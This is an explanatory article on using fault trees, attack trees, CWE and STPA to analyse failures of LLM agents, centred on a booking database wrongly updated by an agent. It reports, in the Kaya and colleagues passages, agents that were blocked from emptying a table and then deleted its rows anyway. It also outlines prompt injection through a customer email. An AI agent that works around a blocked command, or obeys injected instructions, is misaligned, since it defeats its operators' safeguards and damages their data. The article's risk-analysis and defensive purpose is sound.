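# Fault trees, attack trees, weakness chains and STPA for failures that pass through an AI component

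## How a small model error becomes a system failure

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. In an LLM-integrated system, that output feeds other components, such as databases, browsers or email tools, so what the model writes can change something outside the conversation. Some failures of these systems require both a modest model error and an ordinary software flaw after it, such as a database account with more rights than it needs. Safety and security engineers already had four methods that can trace failures with several causes like these: fault tree analysis, attack trees, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

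### From request to effect

The process starts with an input, which may be a typed request or an email, web page or record that the software fetches. The application puts the input into a prompt, together with the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the application makes available to the model, such as one that runs a database query. The model turns the prompt into an output. If the output is plain text for the user, the process ends there. If it is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments, the application runs the tool, which may change a database row, delete a file or send an email.

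The model executes none of this. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the Claude developer documentation, explains that the model emits a structured request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. When developers define a tool themselves, the model never sees the tool's code, so it has only the description and returned results to go on when it writes a call. Ordinary code carries out every harmful act, with whatever permissions somebody gave it.

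*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, decides whether to call a tool, and receives any result as input to the next round; engineers call software that repeats this loop an agent. A mistake in one round can therefore become an input to the next. Most agents that work with data still only read it, according to *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which identifies the move from reading to acting as the central challenge for data management. A user may still catch a wrong answer from an agent that only reads data, but when an agent writes data, its mistake is already in the records.

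### The booking database

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for modelling threats to agents with attack trees, includes a worked hypothetical scenario that shows how easily a small model error can become a system failure. A developer who runs an online booking platform alone uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent. The agent can run commands on the developer's workstation, which give it access to the platform's production database. The web application, a background program that processes payments and a reporting dashboard all depend on that database. The agent's commands run without human confirmation, and nothing limits what they may write.

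One day the developer tells the agent to cancel every unpaid booking that is more than 90 days old, and it responds with this query:

```
UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE created_at < now() - interval '90 days'
```

In SQL, the language of relational databases, the WHERE clause selects the rows to which a command applies. The clause in this query selects by age alone and omits the condition that the payment status be "unpaid". The query is valid, so the database executes it and cancels every booking older than 90 days, including those that customers had paid for and the platform had confirmed.

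The damage then spreads through software that is working as its developers intended. Customers receive cancellation notices for bookings they paid for, the payment program attempts refunds on completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue. Restoring the table from a backup would correct the records and the dashboard, but it would not withdraw the notices or reverse any refunds that had already gone through. The request is routine, and no attacker is involved.

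A model flaw is a wrong or manipulated output of the AI component, whether or not an attacker caused it. In this example, it is the query with the missing condition. A downstream flaw is an ordinary defect in code, configuration or permissions that lets a bad output do harm, such as the unrestricted write access here. A compound failure is a harmful outcome that needs both a model flaw and at least one flaw elsewhere in the system. Van hamme and colleagues point out that a faulty query leaves the bookings intact if it is invalid or only reads data. Unrestricted write access also does no damage as long as every query is right.

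Van hamme and colleagues class the missing condition as a hallucination, but the word more often means that a model presents invented content as real. *Query and Conquer* (2025), a paper on generating SQL with language models, uses it only for tables and columns that do not exist and puts missing conditions in a separate category. The narrower usage is useful in practice because a query that names a non-existent table stops with an error message, while one that lacks a condition runs to the end.

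### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a vocabulary for this kind of sequence. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until an input activates it, and many errors never become failures because the system overwrites the bad value before anything uses it or a safeguard catches it.

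The sequence also runs from one component to the next. When an error reaches the boundary of component A, the service that A gives to component B becomes incorrect. This failure of A is an external fault for B. It can do harm only if B already contains an internal fault that lets it through. Avižienis and colleagues call that internal fault a vulnerability. The terms apply to the booking case as follows.

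| What happens | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|
| Something in the model's training or in the prompt leads it to drop a condition | Fault in the model component, usually impossible to pin down |
| The query under construction lacks "unpaid" | Error inside the model component |
| The model hands over the wrong query | Failure of the model component, and an external fault for the software that executes it |
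| The agent's account may change any row | Internal fault of the platform, dormant until now |
| Paid bookings carry the status "cancelled" | Error in the database |
| Notices, refunds and wrong revenue figures go out | Failure of the platform |

A model's wrong output is therefore a failure or a fault depending on where the analyst draws the boundary. It is a failure of the model, but for the platform it is a fault, and the platform's developers can still decide whether it goes any further. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025), which studies machine-learned perception in automated driving, describes modelling such pathways from fault to failure as a common approach to safety analysis.

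To call an output a failure, an analyst must know what correct service would have been. This difficulty is particular to language models, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a complete definition of failure for them as an open research problem. The booking case is easy because the developer typed the word "unpaid". If the request had been to cancel "the old bookings", the same query would have been a fair reading of it, and much of the fault would lie in the instruction. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such cases, in which a service meets its written specification but still fails because the specification did not describe what people needed.

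Their framework also covers the excessive rights. Wrong settings are configuration faults, and a vulnerability can result from a deliberate decision to leave protections weak for economy or convenience. A developer who gives an agent full access to save time has made such a decision. Security catalogues use the words a little differently. MITRE, which runs the CWE catalogue, defines a weakness in its *CWE Glossary* as a condition in a component that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. It defines a vulnerability as a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. For Avižienis and colleagues, an honest mistake can cause harm through a vulnerability just as an attack can, but MITRE's definition requires that someone can exploit the flaw. The booking agent's write access is therefore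 plainly a weakness in MITRE's terms, but it is a vulnerability only if an attacker could use it.

### How real the two flaws are

The scenario is invented, but the model flaw in it is familiar. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 types of mistakes that models make when they translate plain language into SQL, including leaving out a condition that the user stated. It also examines the wrong queries that one such model, CodeS, produced on two standard tests. Semantic errors, in which the SQL is grammatical but expresses the wrong thing, accounted for 168 of the 170 wrong queries on the first test and 658 of the 667 on the second. The database does not flag such errors. *TAHOE* (2026) notes that detecting them requires either a known correct answer for comparison or a human check. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, language models that judged whether queries were right had an average accuracy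 of about 75%.

Those figures come from old models, and from queries that retrieve data instead of changing it. Newer work suggests that the mistake persists but doesn't establish how often it occurs. *ErrorLLM* (2026) still lists the missing condition among its 12 standard error types. *MongoBench* (2026) uses 300 test items to test whether models can predict what a query will do in MongoDB, a database that stores documents instead of tables, because a model can write a valid delete filter without knowing which documents the filter will remove. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) asked two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, to write database updates, at first without telling them the business rules that applied. The models wrote bare statements that would have broken the rules silently. That mistake is more forgivable than the booking agent's, because nobody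 had told the models the rules. Measuring the booking agent's failure rate would require testing that agent on requests like the one it got wrong.

"Excessive rights" does not quite describe the downstream flaw. Van hamme and colleagues propose a read-only database account as a remedy, which would have saved the bookings but also blocked the correct query, since the developer had asked for a change to the records. Their other proposal, to hold each write until a person confirms it, fits the task better.

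*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) supports this. One part of its experiment used no model and ran a fixed library of 22 scripted mistakes against four relational databases. On the three that have user accounts, accounts set up according to the vendors' advice on minimal rights prevented every deletion of a whole table but none of the mass updates, because an account that may edit one row may usually edit all of them. A filter that rejected dangerous-looking commands stopped the mass updates. But the same people wrote the filter and the mistakes, and its rule against an UPDATE with no WHERE clause would have let the booking query pass, since that query has one. The vendors' minimum backup arrangements prevented all permanent loss of protected rows, though under favourable conditions, since the backup was fresh and no legitimate changes had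 followed it.

So the flaw behind the lost bookings is better described as the lack of any check between a valid write query and its execution. Narrower permissions help with other mistakes, but not reliably. In a second part of Kaya and colleagues' experiment, which used live agents, the database sometimes blocked an agent from emptying or dropping a table, and the agent then deleted rows from the same table in its next command or soon after. This happened in 6 of 36 paired trials of a disk-space task on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The agents ran on small open models, so the rates may not carry over to stronger ones. Still, the result is a problem for any analysis that treats the model's behaviour and the permissions as separate, because here the block changed what the model did next.

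### The same failure with an attacker

An attacker can also cause a model error deliberately. In prompt injection, the attacker places text in a model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and traces the problem to the way developers build prompts. They combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the response as if there were a firm boundary between the two, but current models enforce none. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he warned that the problem may never go away completely and advised defenders to focus on limiting its impact.

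An attacker can also cause the booking failure by hiding an instruction, for example in a customer's support email, that leads the model to write the harmful query. After that, the failure proceeds as it does when the model writes the query by mistake, and the same write access lets the query through.

### Four ways to analyse it

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as the cancellation of paid bookings, and shows which combinations of causes are enough to produce it. An attack tree starts from an adversary's goal and shows the steps that could achieve it, including which are alternatives and which are required together. A CWE description of a failure identifies the known types of weakness that were present, and whether one led to another or all had to be present at once. STPA starts from the commands that pass between the parts of a system. The analyst identifies when giving,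 withholding or mistiming a command would be dangerous, and what in the system's control and feedback would allow that.

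## Building a fault tree that includes a model

Fault tree analysis developed in US aerospace and missile programmes in the 1960s, and two government handbooks set out the standard procedure. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues wrote *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff had been taking a course on the subject since 1975. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues updated it for NASA in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). NASA had been slow to adopt the method. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation had given an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and the result discouraged the agency from such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

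### From the top event to the basic events

The analyst begins by choosing the top event, the unwanted outcome at the root of the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise defining success first and then describing the top event as a failure to achieve it, because if the top event is wrong, the rest of the tree will be wrong too. For the booking database, success means that when the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings, every paid booking keeps its status. The top event is that paid bookings are marked as cancelled after such a request.

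The analyst also decides what to leave out. The tree below omits bugs in the web application and queries that the developer types by hand. It adds a person who reviews each write query before it runs, a safeguard that the original scenario lacked and that Van hamme and colleagues proposed.

The analyst next lists only the immediate causes of the top event. The NASA handbook's example is a tap that gives no water. Either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. Someone who jumps straight to the water company turning off the supply will miss the blocked tap. The analyst then treats each immediate cause as a new event and lists its immediate causes.

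Gates connect an event to its causes. The event above an OR gate happens if any one of the inputs happens. These inputs are more specific versions of the event, as "valve closed by human error" is a more specific version of "valve closed". The event above an AND gate happens only if all the inputs happen. These inputs are separate events that together cause it.

In the booking case, the paid bookings change because the database executes an update that covers them. The update must reach the database, and the agent's account must have permission to run it. The update reaches the database if the model writes it and the reviewer approves it. The model may write it by mistake or because of an injected instruction.

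```
Paid bookings are marked as cancelled
└─ The database executes an update that covers paid bookings
   AND
   ├─ W: the agent's account may change any booking
   └─ Such an update reaches the database
      AND
      ├─ R: the reviewer approves it
      └─ The model writes it
         OR
         ├─ M: the model drops a condition from the request
         └─ J: an injected instruction makes the model write it
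```

The tree contains no event for a broken database, because the database works properly. The handbook's term for this is a command fault, in which a working component acts on a wrong command. Its example is a drawbridge that opens because the operator gave the command at the wrong time. Under the related "No Miracles" rule, if a component's normal working passes the fault along, the analyst must assume that it works normally, so the analyst may not assume that a database crash will happen to stop the fault. Where normal working would stop the fault, the tree must show how that protection fails, which is why the reviewer's approval has its own place in the tree.

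The bottom of the tree consists of basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. The handbook reports more trees that went too deep than trees that stopped too early. A valve has over a hundred parts, but few organisations have failure data for each one, and a list of failed parts makes it hard to see that the problem is the valve. The handbook recommends going deep enough to reveal any dependencies between events, and no deeper than the data and the purpose justify.

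### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if the combination no longer works once any one of its events is missing. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst writes each AND gate as a multiplication and each OR gate as an addition, and then multiplies out the brackets:

```
top event = W · R · (M + J)
          = W · R · M  +  W · R · J
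```

The booking tree has two minimal cut sets. The first consists of the write access (W), the reviewer's approval (R) and the model's mistake. The second has the injected instruction in place of the mistake. Both contain W and R, so removing either one prevents the top event. Making the model more careful removes only the first cut set, and an attacker could still use the second.

If a cut set has only one event, that event alone is enough to cause the top event, and Stamatelatos and colleagues treat such sets as likely weak links. In the original scenario, which had no reviewer, each cut set contains only the write access and one event in the model. The access is always there, so in practice a single model error is enough.

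Analysts can also use the cut sets to check the tree. The handbook suggests asking whether each of the shortest ones would cause the top event in the actual system, then looking through records of past failures for any that the tree omits. A fault tree covers a single top event and includes only the causes that the analyst considered realistic.

### From cut sets to probabilities

If two events A and B are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, the gate formulas are short.

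| Gate | Probability of the event above it |
|---|---|
| AND | P(A) × P(B) |
| OR | P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) |

The OR formula subtracts a term to avoid counting twice the cases in which both events happen. When the probabilities are below about 0.1, that term is so small that analysts usually drop it. They can then approximate the probability of the top event by multiplying the event probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding the results.

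These figures for the booking platform are invented. Write access is always on, the model writes a wrong query in 1 of 500 write requests, the reviewer misses 1 in 4 wrong queries, and the developer makes 40 write requests a week. The calculation leaves out injected instructions. For one request, the probability of the top event is 1 × 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.0005.

A year has 2,080 such requests. The probability that none of them causes a harmful write is 0.9995^2080, or about 0.35, so the probability of at least one harmful write is about 65%. Multiplying 0.0005 by 2,080 gives 1.04, which is the average number of harmful writes in a year and is too large to be a probability. The NASA handbook permits that multiplication as a shortcut only when the result is below 0.1. Otherwise it uses 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate and t is the period. With λt = 1.04, this also gives 65%.

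Without the reviewer, the same model would cause about four harmful writes a year, with a 98% probability of at least one. A reviewer who catches three quarters of the errors prevents most of the damage, but the platform is still more likely than not to have an incident within the year.

These results depend on the model and the reviewer failing independently. The general formula for an AND gate is P(A) × P(B given A), so the reviewer's miss rate has to be measured on wrong queries the model writes, which may look more convincing than errors planted for a test. If the reviewer is also a language model, both may fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common cause failure.

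Independence also fails if the first event changes the system. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, an agent that could not empty a table sometimes deleted its rows instead. For such cases, the handbook recommends defining the second event as "B given that A has occurred" and drawing a separate branch for each order of events if the order matters.

### A permission is not a chance event

Once granted, the booking agent's write access stays in place, whereas the other events in the tree happen from time to time. A fault tree can represent this kind of lasting condition with an INHIBIT gate or a house event. An INHIBIT gate is an AND gate in which one input causes the output event only while a stated condition holds. A house event represents something that is normally true and is not itself a fault. With either symbol, the analyst treats the access as true and gives it a probability of 1.

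For a particular platform, W should be 1 or 0, depending on whether its settings give the agent unrestricted write access. Suppose that a company runs many such platforms and that 1 in 10 has an agent with this access. Each of those platforms has a 65% chance of an incident per year, and the others have none by this route. An analyst who enters 0.1 for W gets 0.00005 per request and about 10% per year for every platform, which is wrong for all of them. The average across the company is 6.5%, but this should not be used to decide about a particular platform when its settings can be checked.

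Giving the account write access only while a write request is running protects against the model changing data during a task that only required reading. It does not protect against the model writing the wrong update during a write request, because the account has write access at that point.

A read-only account makes W false. This removes both cut sets, so the top event becomes impossible within the scope of the tree. A second tree with the top event "a correct cancellation does not go through" would show the drawback.

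Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this reversal with a line that carries water or a signal through two components. An unwanted flow occurs only if both components let it through, so that tree has AND gates, while a flow goes missing if either component blocks it, so that tree has OR gates. Likewise, a booking cancellation fails if the model gets the query wrong, if the reviewer rejects a correct one, or if the account lacks the right to run it. Each added check makes the first top event less likely and the second more likely, and the second is certain if the account is read-only.

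W remains true if an account has fewer permissions but can still edit bookings. This is why minimal rights did not stop any mass updates in Kaya and colleagues' experiment.

### One node or an opened-up model

The booking tree treats the model almost as a black box, but an analyst could also show failures inside it. *HySAFE-AI*, a 2025 paper by Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia, does this for a self-driving car. It focuses on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

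Pitale and colleagues raise three objections to using ordinary fault trees for foundation models. A fault tree treats each part as either working or failed, but a foundation model computes with continuous internal values, and its failures appear as statistical deviations. Analysts must be able to trace causes to build a fault tree, but a model's millions of parameters interact without any clear causal chain. Fault trees also depend on the system behaving stably, but a model's behaviour changes with the context and the sequence of inputs.

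The first two objections are strongest against trees that go inside the model. The booking query that the model outputs either covers paid bookings or does not, and the later causes are in ordinary code. The objection about context still applies when the tree treats the model as a single node. An error rate of 1 in 500 holds for one version of the model and one mix of requests, and the analyst has to measure it again when either changes.

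Pitale and colleagues' driving example is a reference design that combines parts of two published models, GAIA-2 and GenAD. An encoder compresses camera images into an internal representation, other components refine it into a prediction of the scene, and a planner produces a path for the car. An ordinary fault tree would show all of this as one node, but Pitale and colleagues give the blocks their own failure paths. One block may produce a pedestrian who is not there, another may mispredict how other vehicles will move in a snowstorm, and the planner may propose a 90-degree turn at motorway speed.

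In the original design, some of these failures can cause an unsafe outcome on their own. Pitale and colleagues therefore add a policy monitor, which estimates how uncertain the model is and whether the scene resembles its training data, and a safety evaluator, which rejects paths that violate rules or physics. A further component then chooses the highest-confidence path that passes both checks. These additions turn single-point failures into dual or multi-point failures, as the reviewer does in the booking platform. For example, the cut set "the planner proposes an impossible turn" becomes "the planner proposes an impossible turn, and the safety evaluator accepts it".

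Two checks do not necessarily add two events to every cut set, though. Braking hard for an imaginary pedestrian is physically possible, so a physics check may well accept it, and then only the policy monitor could prevent it. The checks also take computing time, which Pitale and colleagues acknowledge could matter when a car has to react quickly.

The evidence that the checks work is thin. Alongside the trees, Pitale and colleagues use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the ways each component can fail and traces the consequences. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three ratings. Two failures share the highest score, 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. In one, imaginary obstacles appear after engineers reduce the model's numerical precision to save memory, and in the other, the system mispredicts other vehicles'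 movements. They score both at 63 with the checks in place.

The paper states that these ratings are expert judgement. In all eight rows of the comparison, only the detection rating improves. That is odd for a remedy such as updating old training data, which should make the failure rarer, not easier to notice. The lower scores reflect the engineers' confidence in their remedies rather than measurements, and an analyst cannot use them as probabilities in a fault tree.

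Opening up a model in this way requires access to its architecture, as Pitale and colleagues note, and a developer who rents a language model over the internet rarely has that access. The developer can still divide the model's node by type of wrong output, such as dropped conditions, misread table names and injected instructions. These types fit under an OR gate, whose inputs are meant to be more specific versions of the event above it. Dividing the node is worthwhile when the types have different remedies or when the reviewer catches some more easily than others. Otherwise, one node with one measured rate is better.

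A fault tree that includes a model contains only the wrong outputs that somebody thought of. The NASA handbook tells analysts to leave out human errors of commission, in which a person takes an unforeseen action, because the range of such actions is almost unlimited. An agent that can write any command poses the same problem. A tree built from component failures is also little help when every part does what its designers intended and harm still follows, which is the case STPA starts from.

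### Working backwards from a target

In an earlier study, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) fitted a smaller machine-learning component into a fault tree. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* describes their analysis of an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. They tested the vehicle in a simulated water tank with six kinds of objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. An image-recognition model, YOLOv3, identified the objects.

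They began with a hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guide words such as "too late" and "wrong value" to each connection between components. For "wrong value" on the connection from object recognition to path planning, they identified misclassification as a cause, and erratic navigation, collisions and failed inspections as consequences. They then wrote out the chain of events between cause and consequence. Each chain became one path in a fault tree. The top event of the tree they show is that the vehicle no longer keeps a safe distance from the equipment.

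Dong and colleagues wanted to use the tree in both directions. An analyst can calculate upwards from the basic events, or start with a tolerable probability for the top event and work out how reliable each component has to be. With the invented booking figures, a limit of 5% per year allows a harmful write in about 1 of 40,000 requests. If the reviewer still misses 1 wrong query in 4, the model must write a wrong query in no more than about 1 of 10,000 requests, a twentieth of its current rate. If the model stays as it is, the reviewer must miss no more than about 1 wrong query in 80.

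The underwater vehicle study did not quantify the top event. It suggested the performance of human divers and remote operators as a standard, but noted that data on this might be lacking. The study also dates from a time when the AI component had one narrow task. An object detector can be wrong in only a few ways, such as missing an object or mislabeling it, while a language model that writes database commands can be wrong in many more.

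### Causes that depend on one another

Gansch and colleagues compare fault trees with an alternative, the causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. A cause can have arrows to several effects, so the diagram does not need to be a tree.

The example is a car with two sensors, each with its own recognition software. The system misses an object when the sensors' combined result does not contain it. The first sensor has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, and the second with dense traffic and long distances. The figures are realistic but do not come from an actual car. These four conditions are independent in the fault tree, but in the network dense traffic also makes it more likely that something hides the object, so a single condition can affect both sensors at once.

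Gansch and colleagues calculate how strongly the probability of a miss depends on each of four conditions. Hidden objects rank third in the fault tree but first in the network. Part of that first place reflects only correlation, because objects are often hidden in dense traffic, which impairs the second sensor whether or not the object is hidden. When nothing hides the object, misses are 2.49 times rarer than on average. If engineers could remove the obstruction without changing the traffic, misses would become only 1.97 times rarer. A fault tree cannot represent this difference because it assumes that its basic events are independent, so observing a condition and changing it give the same result.

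Mistaking a correlation for a cause can lead to bad designs. In one example, a camera recognises objects better in bright light, mainly because bright days tend to have good weather. Adding software that brightens the pictures raises the rate of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%. If the software instead moves the brightness towards a medium level, based on the causal analysis, the rate falls to 5.39%.

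Nodes in a network can also have more than two states. For example, an object may be largely hidden, partly hidden or fully visible. Gates can be probabilistic too. In the driving example, the system misses the object in 95% of the cases in which both sensors miss it, whereas with an AND gate it would miss the object in all of them.

A shared cause would also matter for the booking database. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 request in 10 is complicated. The model gets 1.1% of the complicated requests wrong and 0.1% of the simple ones, and the reviewer would miss 70% of errors in complicated queries and 20% in simple ones. Averaged over all requests, the model errs 1 time in 500 and the reviewer misses 1 error in 4, as before. An analyst who multiplied these averages would still put the probability of a harmful write at 0.0005 per request, or 65% per year. The correct figures are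 0.00095 per request and about 86% per year, because more than half of the model's errors are now in complicated queries, where the reviewer is more likely to miss them.

A fault tree can handle one shared cause if the analyst draws separate branches for complicated and simple requests. With several shared causes the branches multiply, and a network is the better tool, although it needs much more data. In the driving example, the table for hidden objects alone has 27 entries. Gansch and colleagues recommend that experts draw the arrows and that the probabilities come from data, because people are poor at estimating them. Their comparison shows that networks can express more than fault trees. Testing whether networks also predict failures better requires data from a real system, which Gansch and colleagues name as the next step.

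### Software that does not fail at random

A basic objection to all these calculations is that software does not wear out as a pump does. A program given the same input in the same state does the same thing again, so a flaw in it is either present or absent, and it seems meaningless to say that the program fails with a probability of 1 in 500.

The premise is only partly true of language models. Applications often add some randomness to a model's choice of words, so the same request can lead to a correct query one day and a wrong one the next. But the calculation does not need that randomness, because an analyst can count failures per request even if the model always gives the same answer to the same request. Some requests would still lead to errors, and nobody would know which request comes next.

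Dong and colleagues define the failure rate of their image classifier in this way. They take every possible input, weight it by how likely it is to come next, and add up the weights of the inputs that the classifier gets wrong:

```
λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx
```

Here Op(x) describes how likely the input x is in actual use, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. This measure is presented as an extension of the probability of failure on demand, an established measure for conventional software. The NASA handbook also allows a probability per demand for events that have no rate per hour, such as human errors or a relief valve that does not open when the pressure rises.

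The definition and the figure of 65% per year both assume that successive inputs are independent. If the developer instead sends the same 40 requests every week and the model always answers them in the same way, the probability that at least one of them leads to a wrong query is about 8%. That query would return every week, and unless somebody corrected it, a reviewer who misses 1 error in 4 would almost certainly approve it at some point during the year. The average number of harmful writes is still 1.04, but most platforms would have none and a few would have the same one repeatedly.

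The failure rate also applies only to the mix of requests it was measured on. An attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail and may repeat whatever works, so a rate from ordinary use cannot be used to estimate how often an injected instruction will occur. The calculation therefore left out the injected instruction, though the analyst can still include it in the tree and the cut sets.

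## Building and scoring an attack tree

Security engineers use attack trees to analyze deliberate attacks, such as the injected instruction. An attack tree has the same AND and OR gates as a fault tree, but its root is an adversary's goal.

### Goals, steps and costs

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses opening a safe as its main example. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any of these is enough, so an OR node connects them. To learn the combination, the attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which needs an AND node because the owner has to say the combination and the attacker has to be listening.

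The analyst gives each leaf a value and calculates upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, because the attacker needs only one of them. An AND node takes the sum, because the attacker has to pay for every step. The analyst can also combine values in one query. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is bribing the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000.

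The same tree gives different results for different attackers, so the values mean little without a description of the attacker. Organised criminals may pay for an expensive attack and risk prison, while bored graduate students testing a system usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone.

Analysts can list the combinations of steps that succeed, as they list the cut sets of a fault tree. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who can obtain a PIN either by stealing the notebook that contains it or by intercepting transactions and exploiting their weak encryption. Both attacks are minimal. An attacker who takes all three steps also succeeds, but does more than necessary.

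### An adversary who chooses

In *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021) find that the two kinds of tree are similar in structure and qualitative analysis but differ in the quantities analysts calculate and the methods they use to calculate them. In *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), the basic attack steps of an attack tree correspond to the basic events of a fault tree.

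In a fault tree, every cause under an OR gate adds to the probability of the top event, since any of them may occur by chance. In a tree of attack costs, adding a more expensive alternative under an OR gate does not change the cost at that gate, because the attacker will choose the cheapest option. This assumes the attacker knows the options as well as the defender does. A less informed attacker may waste effort on a harder route.

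An adversary also responds to defences. Suppose the owner of the safe raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that bribing them would take $80,000. In Schneier's example, the cost of the goal rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten that person instead. By contrast, when engineers remove one cause from a fault tree, the others normally remain as likely as before. A language model can respond to a defence as an adversary would even when there is no attacker, as the agents in Kaya and colleagues' experiment did when they worked around a blocked command.

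### Order and countermeasures

An ordinary AND gate does not record the order of the steps. An injected instruction has to reach the model before the model can write the harmful query, and the model has to write the query before the database can execute it. A sequential AND gate, usually written SAND, requires its inputs in order. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) cites Jhawar and colleagues for attack trees with SAND gates.

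Gates can be nested, as in this formula from *Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (2022):

```
SAND( OR(D1 and not seen, D2 and not seen), AND(C, K), R2 )
```

The attacker must first reach D1 or D2 unseen, then achieve both C and K in either order, and finally reach R2.

Attack-defence trees add countermeasures. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, attributes them to Kordy and colleagues. The analyst attaches a countermeasure to the attack step it opposes, and can then divide it into parts or attach an attack on the countermeasure itself. For the booking database, a small tree could look like this:

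```
Goal: paid bookings are marked as cancelled
SAND
├─ An injected instruction reaches the model
├─ The model writes the harmful update
└─ The database executes the update
   └─ Defence: a person reviews each write
      └─ Counter-attack: the attacker misleads the reviewer
```

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) treats the tree as a set of choices by both sides. The defender chooses which defences to activate, the attacker chooses which steps to take, and every choice has a cost. An inhibition gate represents the effect of a defence on an incoming attack. An analyst can use these costs to calculate the lowest cost of an attack that is still possible under each defence budget.

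### From a data flow diagram to a risk score

MATRA, the method that Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate on the booking platform, has four stages: system analysis, impact assessment, tree construction and risk quantification.

The analyst first draws a data flow diagram from the system's documentation, source code and configuration. The diagram shows the system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the trust boundaries between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The analyst uses it to identify the assets that need protection and, later, the places where an attack could enter. The booking platform has seven assets, including the production database, the agent's long-term memory and the customers, whom an attacker could deceive through messages sent by the agent.

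The analyst then selects the threat sources that have a credible motive and a way in. Van hamme and colleagues select a malicious customer with low technical capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider, and accidents. For each asset, the people who run the business rate the harm that would result if one of these sources compromised its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low means limited harm and quick recovery, Moderate means noticeable losses and some effort to recover, and High means major disruption with slow or impossible recovery. The ratings produce nine impact scenarios, eight of them High.

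Each scenario becomes the root of a tree with three layers below it. The analyst fills in these layers using the data flow diagram and public threat catalogues, such as those of MITRE and OWASP, a software security non-profit.

| Layer | What it contains | Example: theft of customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Impact scenario | A harm to a particular asset | Customer records leave the platform |
| Objectives | Results that are all necessary for the harm | Manipulate the model, and get the data out |
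| Techniques | General methods for an objective | Prompt injection through outside content |
| Vectors | A technique at one point in this system | A customer's support email |

The likelihood of each vector depends on two ratings. One compares the attacker's capability with the skill the vector requires, and the other estimates how likely the vector is to succeed against the existing controls. An accident needs no capability, so the analyst instead estimates how likely the event is to occur. The vector's final rating cannot exceed that estimate.

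The likelihood of an objective is the highest rating among its vectors, since an attacker will use the easiest. The likelihood of the whole scenario is the lowest rating among its objectives, since all of them have to succeed:

```
likelihood = lowest over objectives of
             (highest over the vectors for that objective)

risk       = likelihood × impact
             with Low = 1, Moderate = 2, High = 3
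```

### The ratings for the booking platform

The accidental cancellation of paid bookings has two objectives, although nobody is pursuing them: the model writes a wrong query, and the query changes data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first as Moderate and the second as High because the agent has unrestricted write access. The risk calculation uses the lower rating, Moderate (2). The impact is High (3), so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6.

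A read-only database role reduces the likelihood of a change to the data from High to Low. This makes the scenario's likelihood Low too, and the risk falls to 3. In the fault tree, the same role made the top event impossible. MATRA's scale has no value for "impossible", so a scenario with High impact can't score below 3, even if a control blocks it completely.

MATRA gives a scenario the highest impact rating from any threat source. The database assessment rates deliberate damage to integrity High and accidental damage only Moderate, so the accident is scored as High too. With a Moderate rating, it would score 4 without the read-only role and 2 with it. The wrong notices and refunds may justify the higher rating, but a reader who sees only the score of 6 cannot tell that it depends on this choice.

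Van hamme and colleagues publish no score for their other remedy, in which a person confirms each write.

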